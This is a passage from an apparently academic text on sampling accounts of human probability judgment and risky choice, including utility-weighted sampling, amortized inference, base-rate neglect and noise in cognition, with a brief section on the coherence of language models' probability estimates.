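Incoherent judgments can lose people money. Someone who values a £1 bet on "icy and frosty" at 25p and a £1 bet on "icy" at 21p could buy the first and sell the second. They would lose at least 4p whatever the weather, because the bet they bought never pays out unless the one they sold does too. Zhu and colleagues argue that a person who samples can't avoid incoherence. Even raw shares are incoherent on any single occasion if each comes from a new sample, so it may be better to give up coherence on average in return for more accurate estimates.

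Even with small samples, however, the person could avoid this trade by applying one consistent prior to the four possible kinds of day: icy and frosty, only icy, only frosty, and neither. If they add half an imaginary day to each kind, a conjunction gets half an imaginary success, while "icy" gets a whole one because it includes two kinds of day. The average estimate for "icy" is still 21.4 percent with five samples, but the estimate for "icy and frosty" with three samples falls from 25.4 to 15.4 percent. With equal sample sizes, all the sums that should cancel would cancel on average.

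Zhu and colleagues recognise this alternative and note that it is no harder to calculate. They suggest that people use the same correction for every question because it is often unclear what counts as a single event. For example, knocking down a coconut might or might not include leaving it intact. If that is right, the conjunction fallacy comes from both having few samples and using a convenient rule that ignores the structure of the question.

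Coherence and accuracy are also connected mathematically, because for any incoherent set of judgments there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a 60 percent chance has a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while 50 percent for each would give 0.50. But earlier studies often found little relation between people's coherence and their accuracy. University of Warwick researchers re-examined the relation in a larger experiment, in which novices, occasional players and experts judged poker probabilities. More coherent groups were more accurate, and so were more coherent individuals. In the researchers' sampling model, coherence and accuracy both improve as people draw more samples, which explains this result. The model can also reproduce the earlier null results.

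Language models show some of the same incoherence. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events. They found the human pattern in the sums that should cancel, and the models' estimates also varied most near 50 percent. Newer models are more coherent. On the election questions, Imannezhad and colleagues found conjunction fallacies in 19 percent of GPT-5's judgments, compared with 59 percent of people's, and GPT-5 almost never violated complementarity. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models problems in which they had to infer a hidden fact, such as a source's reliability, and compared their direct answers with the answers implied by their other judgments. They differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The inconsistencies were larger for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek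 V4-Pro and persisted when the questions were reworded, but they were not all in the same direction. In every model, answers tended to be less accurate when inconsistencies were larger.

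## Choosing which outcomes to simulate: extreme events and risky choice

Someone who draws a few outcomes in proportion to their probability can easily overlook a disaster, as in the earlier example of Russian roulette. The problem is worse when the disaster is very rare. If a motorcycle ride without a helmet had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the rider would need almost 700,000 samples for a 50% chance of considering it.

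In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) propose that people imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur, then partly correct for this by giving those outcomes less weight.

### Drawing a disaster more often

This is importance sampling, applied to the outcomes of a decision. Suppose a walker can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. A safe crossing has a 99 percent chance and is worth 1 point, while falling in has a 1 percent chance and loses 200. The expected value is

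0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01

so the walker should go round. With five plain samples, there is a 95 percent chance that none is a fall, and the walker will then cross.

Now suppose the walker imagines falling in half of the samples. To correct for this, each fall gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each safe crossing a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A fall then counts as −4 points instead of −200, and a safe crossing as 1.98 instead of 1. The average is still −1.01, but the samples vary less, so the typical error (root mean squared error) with five samples is 1.3 points, compared with 8.9 for plain sampling.

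That calculation requires the exact weights. In Lieder and colleagues' model, people know only the relative weights, here 99 to 1, so they divide by the total weight of the samples they draw. This correction works badly with few samples. If all five samples are falls, which happens one time in 32, there is no safe crossing to weigh them against, and the walker concludes that falling in is certain.

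| Samples | Average judged chance of falling in | Typical error, plain | Typical error, relative weights | Refuses to cross, plain | Refuses to cross, relative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 141 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 8.9 | 35 | 5% | 81% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 6.3 | 6.6 | 10% | 83% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 1.2 | 18% | 94% |

With up to ten samples, the walker makes the right choice far more often using the weighted estimate, although it is less accurate than the plain one. Lieder and colleagues justify their method by its smaller squared error, but their derivation relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only as the number of samples grows. With very few samples, the better argument for the method is that it improves decisions, even if it exaggerates the danger.

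### Probability times extremity

To find the best distribution to draw from, they start with the approximate variance of the estimate after s samples:

variance ≈ (1/s) × Σ p(o)² / q(o) × (u(o) − E)²

Here p(o) is the probability of outcome o, q(o) is how often the person draws it, u(o) is its utility (how good or bad it is), and E is the expected utility. The variance is smallest when q(o) is proportional to

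p(o) × |u(o) − E|

For the lake, this gives 0.99 × 2.01 for a safe crossing and 0.01 × 198.99 for a fall. Both are about 1.99, so the walker should imagine each outcome half of the time. The same is true of any gamble with two outcomes, because the deviations above and below the average, weighted by their probabilities, are always equal in size.

The rule uses E, which the person is trying to estimate, so the model replaces E with a reference point ū, such as the average result of similar past decisions. In this method, called utility-weighted sampling, people simulate an outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the distance of its utility from ū.

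The rule determines which outcomes come to mind too often. The small number of samples explains why the weights fail to correct for this, and the overestimation in the table almost disappears by 20 samples. Lieder and colleagues derive the relation

relative overestimation = (1/s) × (c − 1/|u(o) − ū|)

where c is an upper limit. People should therefore overestimate extreme events most, and the bias should shrink as they draw more samples.

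### Memories as samples

The samples could come from memory. Shi, Griffiths, Feldman and Sanborn showed in *Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference* (2010) that exemplar models can carry out importance sampling. The stored examples act as samples from the prior, and the model weights each one by its similarity to the new case.

Suppose someone glimpses a fish and tries to judge its length. They recall three fish of 8, 9 and 12 centimetres, whose similarities to the glimpse are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The estimate is

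(0.5 × 8 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.3 × 12) / (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 9.25

This approximates the Bayesian answer if similarity falls off with distance in the same way as the likelihood. The person only has to remember fish and never has to represent a probability distribution.

In utility-weighted sampling, memory also stores some examples more strongly than others. Each experience leaves a trace whose strength is the distance of the outcome from ū. If ū is the average result, a gambler who has lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once has a ū of minus 26 cents, and the win will come to mind half of the time. Lieder and colleagues suggest that the brain could store memories this way by learning more from more surprising rewards and losses, without having to work out the rule.

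### From simulation to risk preferences

In the model, people choosing between two options simulate pairs of outcomes, and they simulate a pair more often when its outcomes differ greatly in utility. The weights that correct for this oversampling cancel the size of each difference, so people only have to count how many simulated pairs favour each option. Suppose someone must choose between $1 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $99 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1. They would imagine winning in about 84 percent of their simulations. With two simulations, they would choose the gamble, which has the higher expected value, 84 percent of the time.

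People tend to take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to avoid risks when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. Over-simulating extreme outcomes is not enough to explain it. Given a choice between a 1 percent chance of $100 and a certain $1, the model simulates winning and losing equally often on average, so it predicts no preference. The same happens with a 99 percent chance of $100 and a certain $99.

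The model produces the pattern only because it adds noise to the utilities. Losing the first gamble is only $1 worse than taking the certain payment, and the noise reverses this small difference about 48 percent of the time. It almost never reverses the $99 advantage of winning. Many simulated losses therefore count in favour of the gamble, and the model takes the risk. With a 99 percent chance of winning, the small difference is the advantage of winning, so many simulated wins count against the gamble. When the gambles involve losses instead of gains, these preferences reverse. Drawing more samples doesn't remove this kind of bias, because the noise shifts every count in the same direction. Lieder and colleagues predict that for certain decisions, further thought will make people's risk preferences more biased.

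The model also reproduces the Allais paradox, but only weakly. One lottery offers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 and a 1 percent chance of nothing, and the other offers a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The remaining 66 percent pays the same amount in both, so that amount shouldn't affect the choice. Yet most people prefer the second lottery when it is $2,400 and the first when it is zero. When it is $2,400, the model uses 42 percent of its simulations on the 1 percent chance of ending up with nothing. In the rest, the first lottery is better by only $100, a difference that noise often reverses. The model therefore chooses the second lottery 56 percent of the time. When the shared amount is zero, it chooses the first lottery, but only 50.4 percent of the time. Its preference reverses as people's does, but the effect is much smaller.

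### Judging how often things happen

To test the prediction about frequencies, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. They analysed the answers of the 78 who passed the attention checks. Across 37 events, overestimation rose with judged extremity (rank correlation 0.46). Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and of fatal accidents by a factor of 35, but underestimated the frequency of moving home by 52 percent. One exception was major injury or illness, which participants rated as 85 percent extreme but did not reliably overestimate.

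This is weak support, because the more extreme events were also rarer (a correlation of −0.67). In the Bayesian sampler, estimates shift towards 50 percent, so people would overestimate rare events even when those events are trivial.

Experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2014) avoid this problem by making extreme and moderate outcomes equally likely. People chose repeatedly between doors and learned from experience what was behind them. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal chances. Two more doors had the corresponding losses. Afterwards, people tended to think of the 40-point gains and losses before the zeros, and judged them more frequent.

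Utility-weighted sampling predicts this effect but makes it too strong. The average result is close to zero, so a zero is barely extreme. Without noise, the model would never sample a zero, and no weight can correct for an outcome that is never sampled. Even with noise and four samples, the fitted model estimates the chance of the large gain at 83 percent and the large loss at 87.5 percent, which is more extreme than people's estimates. A later version that learns from each trial comes closer to those estimates.

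In a second experiment, Madan and colleagues added 40 points to every outcome. Zero was now the worst outcome instead of a middling one, and the memory biases remained. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* also found that, in every group, more people recalled the extreme outcomes (0 and 80 points) first. How extreme an outcome is thus seems to depend on the other outcomes people have experienced, as the model requires.

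### Choices from experience and description

The memory bias also affects choices. People who learn from experience take more risks for gains than for losses when the outcomes are equally likely. In the last block of Madan and colleagues' second experiment, participants chose the risky door 55 percent of the time with the better pair of doors and 14 percent with the worse pair. The fitted model gives 60 and 31 percent. When people read descriptions of gambles instead, they usually take more risks for losses. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* found this difference within the same participants.

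In its original form, prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, can't give one 50 percent outcome more weight than the other, because an outcome's weight depends on its probability. Utility-weighted sampling can, because the weight depends on how extreme the outcome is. The model used two samples and one set of parameters for four experiments by Ludvig and colleagues, and its predictions correlated at 0.73 with how often people took risks.

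People who learn from experience often choose as if rare events were even rarer than they are, perhaps because they have seen or recalled few of them. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found that this underweighting was considerably larger than the overweighting of extreme outcomes, and that the two effects added together. People might therefore give too little weight to a rare disaster, even if they remember it well.

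Lieder and colleagues also tested the model on data from a prediction tournament. They fitted it to one set of problems and used it to predict choices on 60 others. The table gives the mean squared error for gambles that people read about.

| Model | Error | Predicts the preferred option |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-weighted sampling | 0.027 | 87% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.084 | 93% |
| Cumulative prospect theory with random variation | 0.012 | – |

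The sampling model's advantage in the comparison with the second row comes mostly from being random, as people are. Prospect theory predicts better once it allows random variation. For gambles that people learned about from experience, the learning version of utility-weighted sampling had an error of 0.012, which was not reliably worse than the 0.007 of the tournament's best model. A model based on remembered instances later did reliably better.

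### Asking people to generate outcomes

In all these tests, researchers infer the samples from people's choices or memories. Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to produce the samples themselves, in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*. Participants read about two gambles and spent two minutes typing imagined outcomes, alternating between the gambles, before choosing which gamble to take. The researchers analysed data from 51 people in one experiment and 46 in another, who produced about 25 outcomes per gamble.

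People generated rare outcomes too often and common ones too rarely. According to the fitted lines, an outcome with a 1 percent chance made up about 7 percent of responses in the first experiment and 11 percent in the second, while one with an 80 percent chance made up 70 and 66 percent. An outcome's value made no reliable difference, as an extra £100 went with an increase of less than one percentage point in its share of responses. Successive outcomes weren't independent, though importance samples should be. In the first experiment, people repeated the previous outcome 57 percent of the time, when 63 percent would be expected by chance. When a gamble had more than two outcomes, people tended to move to ones with similar values.

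Spicer and colleagues conclude that the results do not support utility-weighted sampling, but the overall rates alone are weaker evidence than they appear. Six of the eight risky gambles had two outcomes. In a two-outcome gamble, the rarer outcome is always further from the average, so a bias towards rare outcomes resembles a bias towards extreme ones. One gamble paid £101 with a 1 percent chance and £1 otherwise. Utility-weighted sampling without noise would draw the £101 half the time. With noise, it would draw the £101 less often, because noise makes the two outcomes more similar in extremity.

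The first responses are stronger evidence against the model because they followed the stated probabilities, with no reliable bias towards rare or valuable outcomes. The model's bias is meant to help people who have time for only a few samples, so it should appear in the first responses.

*Probability, but not utility, influences repeated mental simulations of risky events* (Li, Falbén and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of an outcome's value separately from that of its rarity. In the first experiment, 28 people imagined drawing slips numbered 0 to 10 from a bag and said the results aloud for four minutes. In different rounds the numbers meant nothing, points won or points lost. If people drew each number in proportion to the points at stake, the average would rise from 5 to 7 in the rounds with points. A model in which value had no effect fitted 27 of the 28 people better than utility-weighted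 sampling did. It also fitted 26 of 36 people better in a second experiment, where they imagined the number of heads in ten coin tosses. A point was worth only a penny in the first experiment, so larger stakes might have more effect. *Does Outcome Utility Bias the Mental Simulations of Risky Events?* reports four experiments with 206 people, most of whom again showed no effect of value. A minority favoured good outcomes, and this group was larger when money was more prominent, but utility-weighted sampling predicts that people will also favour extreme losses.

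People may generate outcomes differently when they say or type them than when they imagine them before a choice, for example because they are trying to look random. But *Random Generation is What Comes to Mind* found nearly identical departures from randomness when people tried to be random and when they reported whatever came to mind. Typed outcomes also helped predict people's choices. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, adding them to the gambles' descriptions raised prediction accuracy from 67 to 72 percent.

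### Probability weighting and availability

For described gambles, the generated outcomes look more like prospect theory's probability weighting, which exaggerates small chances whatever the prize. Prospect theory doesn't explain where the exaggeration comes from. Over-generation may not explain it either, because the first samples appear to be unbiased and people usually take about 10 seconds over such a choice, which is enough time for perhaps a few samples.

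Utility-weighted sampling has better support as a theory of memory. In the door experiments, people remembered extreme outcomes too well even when these were no rarer than moderate ones, and people with a stronger memory bias also made more biased choices. Tversky and Kahneman's idea of availability already implied that memorable events would seem frequent, but they treated this as a flaw of a useful shortcut and did not say which events ought to be memorable. Lieder and colleagues propose that the most memorable events should be those that matter most to decisions, because remembering them well improves choices even though it distorts beliefs about frequency. This would also explain why the students' predictions about poems were unbiased, since little depends on how long a poem is.

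A memory system that retained anything emotional would produce many of the same results, so those results can't show that the bias exists because it improves decisions. The theory makes a more specific prediction that someone who expected a large reward and received nothing will later overweight that outcome, while someone who expected nothing will not. It also predicts that encouraging people to simulate a decision more often will reduce the influence of extreme events. In the second experiment of Spicer and colleagues, people chose before and after spending two minutes generating outcomes, and they were more willing to take the riskier gamble afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction if the rare large prizes attracted them, but the experiment had no comparison group that chose twice without generating outcomes in between.

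## Reusing earlier inferences instead of starting afresh

Most of the algorithms described so far treat every question as new. Someone using them to estimate the chance that a photograph shows an object beginning with C would have to start again if the next question were about C or R. Reusing the first answer would save much of the work. Computer scientists call this amortized inference, because it spreads the work of a computation over many questions. It also carries errors from one answer to the next and makes people's judgments depend on the questions they have seen before.

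### Stored samples and learned shortcuts

One option is to store the samples. A person who has imagined 20 rooms containing a table, and counted those with a C object, can go through the same 20 rooms again when the question changes to R. This requires no new sampling, but the person has to remember all 20 rooms, and those rooms are little help if the next photograph shows a road. Dasgupta also considers a version in which the person remembers only the answer. To judge "C or R", they work out the R part and combine it with their earlier answer about C. This takes very little memory but works only when the new question contains the old one. With either method, an error in the first answer affects the second.

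The other form of amortized inference is a learned mapping from data to answers. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients doesn't have to consider every disease afresh, because a familiar pattern of symptoms suggests a diagnosis immediately. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (2022) describes such a mapping as a function that gives its answer in a single pass once learned. The mapping can also handle combinations of symptoms the doctor has never seen. But the same mapping has to serve many problems, so it fits common ones best and may be badly wrong about rare ones. Thinking for longer doesn't help unless the doctor returns to a slower method.

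### How one question shifts the next answer

Dasgupta and colleagues looked for reuse in three online experiments, published in 2018 as *Remembrance of inferences past*. The experiments used the photograph task, in which likely examples raise people's estimates and unlikely ones lower them. In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 78 people, who each answered six pairs of questions, with 20 seconds per question. The first question in a pair might ask about objects beginning with C, and it came with likely examples, unlikely examples or none. The second asked about objects beginning with either of two letters, such as C or R, and never included examples.

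| Examples in the first question | Average first answer | Average second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 59.4% | 58.5% |
| None | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| Unlikely | 31.4% | 46.4% |

Unlikely examples lowered the second answer by 10 points, more than half their effect on the first answer. The effect of likely examples was too small to detect in a simple comparison, but a regression that accounted for differences between people and questions showed a reliable increase of 4.4 points.

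A low first answer might simply have acted as an anchor for the second. To test this, the next experiment, with 80 people, left the letter from the first question out of half of the second questions. For example, a question about C might be followed by one about T or R. Anchoring should work equally well in both cases, but people's errors on the two questions had a correlation of 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and only 0.15 when they didn't.

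The same experiment tested whether people store their first answer or the samples behind it. Participants had to remember three digits during either the first or the second question, which should reduce the number of samples they draw for that question. If people reuse the first answer, remembering digits during the first question should increase the carry-over, because that answer will be more biased. If they reuse the samples, remembering digits during the second question should increase it, because fewer new samples will dilute the old ones. Unlikely examples lowered the second answer by 6.9 points when the digits came with the first question and by 3.2 points when they came with the second. Likely examples raised it by 5.8 and 5.3 points, respectively.

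Dasgupta concludes that people reuse the answer, but these differences are small compared with standard errors of about 2 points on each figure. There is better evidence that people reuse something. When they had to remember digits while answering the second question, they remembered the digits better if that question shared a letter with the first, as if they had already done part of the work of answering it.

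In the third experiment, the letter stayed the same but the visible object changed. After a question about a chair, people might be asked about a similar object, such as a book, which tends to appear alongside the same kinds of things, or a dissimilar one, such as a road. Likely examples reliably raised the second answer only when the objects were similar, although the difference between similar and dissimilar objects narrowly missed statistical significance. Unlikely examples had no detectable effect on the second answer.

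If people reuse answers more when objects are similar, they need some way to recognise the similarity. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the two posteriors, which people can't do before working them out. A learned mapping avoids this problem, because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs.

### Neglecting the base rate or the evidence

Learned mappings may also explain why people make opposite errors in different experiments. In the 1960s, experimenters told people how many red and blue poker chips were in each of two kinds of bag, drew some chips, and asked which kind of bag the chips came from. People changed their beliefs too little, which is the conservatism described earlier.

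Kahneman and Tversky later found that people could also pay too little attention to the prior, an error known as base-rate neglect. They gave two groups a description of Jack, who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. One group read that he came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that he came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The groups' average estimates of the chance that Jack was an engineer were 50 and 55 percent. If 50 percent was right for one group, the other group's estimate should have differed by about 34 points.

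A two-urn example shows both errors. Suppose a wheel selects the left urn 90 percent of the time and the right urn 10 percent. The left urn contains 3 blue balls and 7 red, and the right contains 7 blue and 3 red. Someone draws a blue ball from the selected urn. The odds that it came from the left urn are

9 × 3/7 = 27/7

which is a probability of 79 percent. Researchers often describe errors by adding two exponents:

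judged odds = (prior odds)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

Under Bayes' rule, a and b both equal 1. If a is below 1, the person underweights the base rate, and if b is below 1, they underweight the evidence.

| Weights | Judged odds | Judged chance of the left urn |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9 × 0.43 = 3.9 | 79% |
| Half weight on the base rate | 3 × 0.43 = 1.3 | 56% |
| No weight on the base rate | 1 × 0.43 = 0.43 | 30% |
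| Half weight on the evidence | 9 × 0.65 = 5.9 | 85% |

### A small network that learns to infer

In *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman propose that people learn a mapping with limited capacity, which becomes most accurate for the problems they meet most often. Dasgupta represents it with a small neural network. The network receives the prior, the contents of the urns and the balls drawn, and produces a probability. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over the problems it meets:

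Σ Q(h) × log [Q(h) / P(h | d)]

Here Q is the network's answer and P is the exact posterior. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they match. In the two-urn example it is 0.14 for an answer of 56 percent and 0.56 for an answer of 30 percent. The network can learn without being given the correct answers, because it needs only the prior and likelihood of each hypothesis. This makes the theory more plausible, since people rarely find out what probability they should have given.

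A network with only two internal units can't fit every problem, so it gives nearly the same answer for strong and very strong evidence. A meta-analysis by Benjamin found that people underweight evidence more when samples are larger and when the urns differ more. After training on the problems from 15 experiments, the two-unit network reproduced both patterns and also underweighted priors. With eight units, these errors mostly disappeared.

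The network gives the least weight to the information that was least useful for predicting the correct answers in its training problems. Griffin and Tversky told people that a spun coin lands on one side three times in five, without saying which side, and asked how likely it was that the coin favored heads. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 are equally good evidence for heads, because both have three more heads than tails, and the correct answer is 77 percent each time. But people gave the share of heads a weight of 0.81 and the number of spins only 0.31, when both should be 1. The network's weights were 0.67 and 0.48. In its training problems, the share of heads explained more of the variation in the correct answers than the number of spins did.

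### Changing the problems people meet

Dasgupta and colleagues tested this directly by giving 201 people problems like the two-urn example. One group first completed 80 trials in which the urns were nearly alike but the wheel was informative, favouring one urn with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9. In the other group's trials, the urns differed clearly and the wheel was close to even. Both groups then received the same kinds of test problems. The last column of the table shows the fitted weights applied to the example above.

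| | Weight on the prior | Weight on the evidence | Chance of the left urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| People trained with informative wheels | 0.88 | 0.70 | 79% |
| People trained with informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 72% |
| Network trained with informative wheels | 0.80 | 0.21 | 83% |
| Network trained with informative urns | 0.29 | 0.71 | 51% |

(The first group of people get the example right only because their two errors cancel out.)

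As the theory predicts, people gave more weight to the information that had been useful in training. But training changed their weights much less than it changed the network's, perhaps because they had already learned from a lifetime of other problems. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the effect better than its predicted size. It also can't rule out the simpler explanation that people who had seen 80 nearly useless wheels stopped paying much attention to the wheel.

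The theory offers a less convincing explanation of the cab problem, another case of base-rate neglect. In a city where 15 percent of cabs are Green and the rest Blue, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that a cab was Green. The probability that the witness is correct is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41 percent, but someone who ignores the base rate will say 80 percent. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people respond more to the base rate when they answer the problem twice with different base rates. The network does the same, because it learns to ignore any number that never varies. However, a network trained only on cities with 15 percent Green cabs could ignore the base rate and still learn to answer 41 percent. The theory can therefore explain an answer of 80 percent only if people learned their mapping elsewhere, from problems in which base rates mattered little.

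Experience outside the laboratory seems to matter. Cohen and colleagues found that people followed Bayes' rule more closely in medical and other everyday problems when the numbers were believable. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) gives a 50 percent base rate for pneumonia as an example of an unbelievable number. In simulations, the network's answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.78 when the test problems resembled its training, and at 0.14 when they didn't.

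### Explanations that need no learning

Kahneman and Tversky explained base-rate neglect by representativeness, the idea that people judge Jack by how much he resembles an engineer. This accounts for their own results but not for the poker chips, where people gave too little weight to the evidence. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) proposes that disrupting a neural network's connections flattens its stored priors until all hypotheses look equally likely. This could explain why people neglect base rates they learned long ago, but in the urn experiment the wheel showing the base rates was on the screen. The proposal also doesn't explain conservatism.

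Early explanations of conservatism have the opposite limitation. Edwards suggested that people might think the bags' contents are more alike than they are, but people underweight even a single chip after being told the exact proportions. Others suggested that people avoid extreme answers, but in some experiments the amount of underweighting changed while the correct answer stayed the same. Sampling can also produce conservatism, as when the person recalls a few summer days and responds too little to grey clouds. But recalling days from the prior doesn't explain why people would neglect the prior.

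An advantage of the learning theory is that it covers both errors and predicts when each should occur. Its weakness is that nobody has measured the problems people meet in daily life, so outside experiments that control the training, a modeller can explain almost any error by assuming a suitable history, much as one can by assuming a suitable prior. The small effect of payment is also a difficulty for some versions of the theory. Dasgupta notes that if people could devote more capacity to a problem when accuracy matters, paying them should reduce base-rate neglect, but incentives have had little effect. That result is consistent with a mapping that has fixed capacity.

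### Approximations that do not sample

Training the network is a variational method because it searches the distributions the network can produce for the one closest to the posterior. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) distinguishes iterative methods, which repeat this search for every question, from amortized methods, which learn a function that gives the result.

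Variational methods often treat related variables as independent, which can cause lasting errors. Suppose an animal receives food after a light and a tone are presented together, and knows that exactly one of them predicts food. The exact posterior gives each a 50 percent chance and includes the fact that if one predicts food, the other doesn't. An animal that stores the two probabilities separately loses that connection. If the tone alone is later followed by food, the animal raises the tone's probability to 100 percent but leaves the light's at 50 percent instead of lowering it to zero.

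According to Sanborn, sampling more easily explains why people's answers vary, why they stay close to a starting point and why early observations can dominate, while variational methods more easily explain stable biases, especially effects of the order in which people learn things. In one such effect, called highlighting, people first learn that symptoms A and B indicate one disease, and later that A and C indicate another. When they see A alone, they tend to choose the first disease, but when they see B and C together, they tend to choose the second.

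Purely probabilistic models have not explained highlighting together with forward and backward blocking, in which learning about one cue affects beliefs about another. Daw, Courville and Dayan reproduced all three effects with a model partway between full inference and complete independence. A particle filter can also produce backward blocking, so that effect alone doesn't favour variational methods. Sanborn suggests that the brain may use both, with sampling inside local regions and variational approximations determining what information passes between them. If so, highlighting should vary randomly from one occasion to the next.

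### Meta-learned models

The network in the urn studies learns how to use a prior and likelihood it is given. A meta-learned model also learns the prior from the problems themselves. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 centimetres. Suppose average lengths across species have a mean of 10 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3, and lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule then predicts 13.8 centimetres for the next insect, slightly less than the 14.3 average of the three.

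A modeller could instead train a network on many simulated species, scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next length. No method can score better on average than the Bayesian prediction, so training pushes the network towards it. Binz and colleagues argue that this lets researchers build rational models even when they can't write down the prior or likelihood. Researchers can also limit the network's complexity to represent limited resources. *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) uses this approach to explain the simple rules people use to make decisions.

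Sanborn, Yan and Tsvetkov (2024), in *Combining meta-learned models with process models of cognition*, object that constraining neural networks is an awkward way to study biases in judgment. They propose using a meta-learned model to produce the posterior for the actual images or words in an experiment, and a rational process model to draw samples from it. The two are complementary because samplers need a posterior to draw from, while Dasgupta's network can carry the effect of likely examples over to a later question but can't explain how the effect arises. Dasgupta had similarly suggested that a learned mapping could provide the starting point for a Markov chain, which would explain where anchors come from when nobody supplies one.

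The two parts of such a model would be hard to separate, because both can produce the same bias. When Dasgupta trained the network on the distribution of probabilities that Zhu and colleagues had estimated from everyday language, the network pulled its answers towards 50 percent, as their Bayesian sampler does. Its answers also varied most near 50 percent, even though it did not randomly sample hypotheses when answering. But a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same question, so explaining why people's answers change still requires sampling or some other source of noise.

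Later work has focused on making the training problems realistic. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used language models to generate many everyday tasks and trained a meta-learned model on them. Across 15 experiments on learning functions, learning categories and making decisions, the model predicted people's individual responses better than several established cognitive models. This suggests that some apparent errors in the laboratory come from expectations suited to everyday tasks more than from limited computation.

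## Testing which algorithm people use

The explanations so far use a different algorithm for each bias: particle filters for order effects, Markov chains for anchoring, and independent samples with a correction for the conjunction fallacy. The University of Warwick researchers want to know whether a single sampling algorithm produces all of these biases. Average answers are poor evidence of which algorithm people use, because very different algorithms can produce the same average.

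Repeated answers are more informative because their order can help distinguish algorithms. Suppose two people each guess a distance 100 times, and both sets of guesses average 50 kilometres with the same spread. If one person draws independent samples, a guess of 40 doesn't help predict the next one, but if the other runs a Markov chain, the guess after a 40 will usually be close to 40. Researchers can also distinguish algorithms by how much successive guesses change and how long each answer takes.

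### Where the noise comes from

These tests work only if the algorithm causes the variation in people's answers. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of variation. Sensory noise arises before the reasoning starts, as in a blurred glimpse. Computational noise arises during the reasoning, and response noise arises after it ends, as when a finger hits the wrong key.

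Choices between gambles offer one way to separate sensory noise from other sources of inconsistency. People can easily read the amounts and chances, so sensory noise should hardly matter. Yet when people see the same pair of gambles again, they reverse their choice about a quarter of the time if the expected values are similar. Some of these reversals come from a gradual shift towards safer choices, but in an analysis that allowed for the shift, more than 14 percent of repeated choices were still inconsistent.

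People are much more consistent when one gamble is better in every respect. A 15 percent chance of £30 and a 10 percent chance of £10 beats a 10 percent chance of £30 and a 15 percent chance of £10, however much someone values money. In two studies, people were inconsistent about such pairs only 2.4 and 5.5 percent of the time. Slips of the finger don't explain the difference, because they should be equally common for both kinds of pair. Random error in each gamble's overall value doesn't explain it either, because these two gambles are worth £5.50 and £4.50 on average, and an error could easily reverse such a small difference. Sanborn and colleagues favour the explanation that people value money slightly differently on each occasion, since every sensible way of valuing it leads to the same choice here. People might also be consistent because they notice that one gamble is better.

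The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016), which Sanborn and colleagues describe. People saw a series of striped patches and had to combine the clues from each to choose the correct response. Response noise is added once, at the end, while computational noise is added with every clue and accumulates. If each clue adds an independent error with a spread of 1 unit, the total error has a spread of 2 after four clues and 3 after nine. Drugowitsch and colleagues varied the number of clues and possible responses, and found that computational noise explained almost all of the deviation from ideal performance.

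A fixed but faulty rule, such as always giving the last patch too much weight, could also make people deviate from the ideal. The researchers therefore showed people the same series more than once, since a faulty rule would produce the same error each time while random errors would vary. They attributed about two thirds of the noise to randomness in the inference.

This result doesn't show that people were sampling, because any unreliable calculation would be noisy. In one comparison of models of computational noise in perception, simple sampling came third. The proportions also depend on the task. A later study of visual search found similar imperfections in computation when people could look for as long as they liked, but sensory noise contributed more when they could look only briefly.

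### Three patterns in repeated answers

If people's errors were simple noise, they should follow a bell curve, and each should be independent of the last. Psychologists have tested this by demonstrating an interval, such as three seconds, and asking people to reproduce it by tapping a key up to 1,000 times without feedback. The taps show three patterns that simple noise would not produce.

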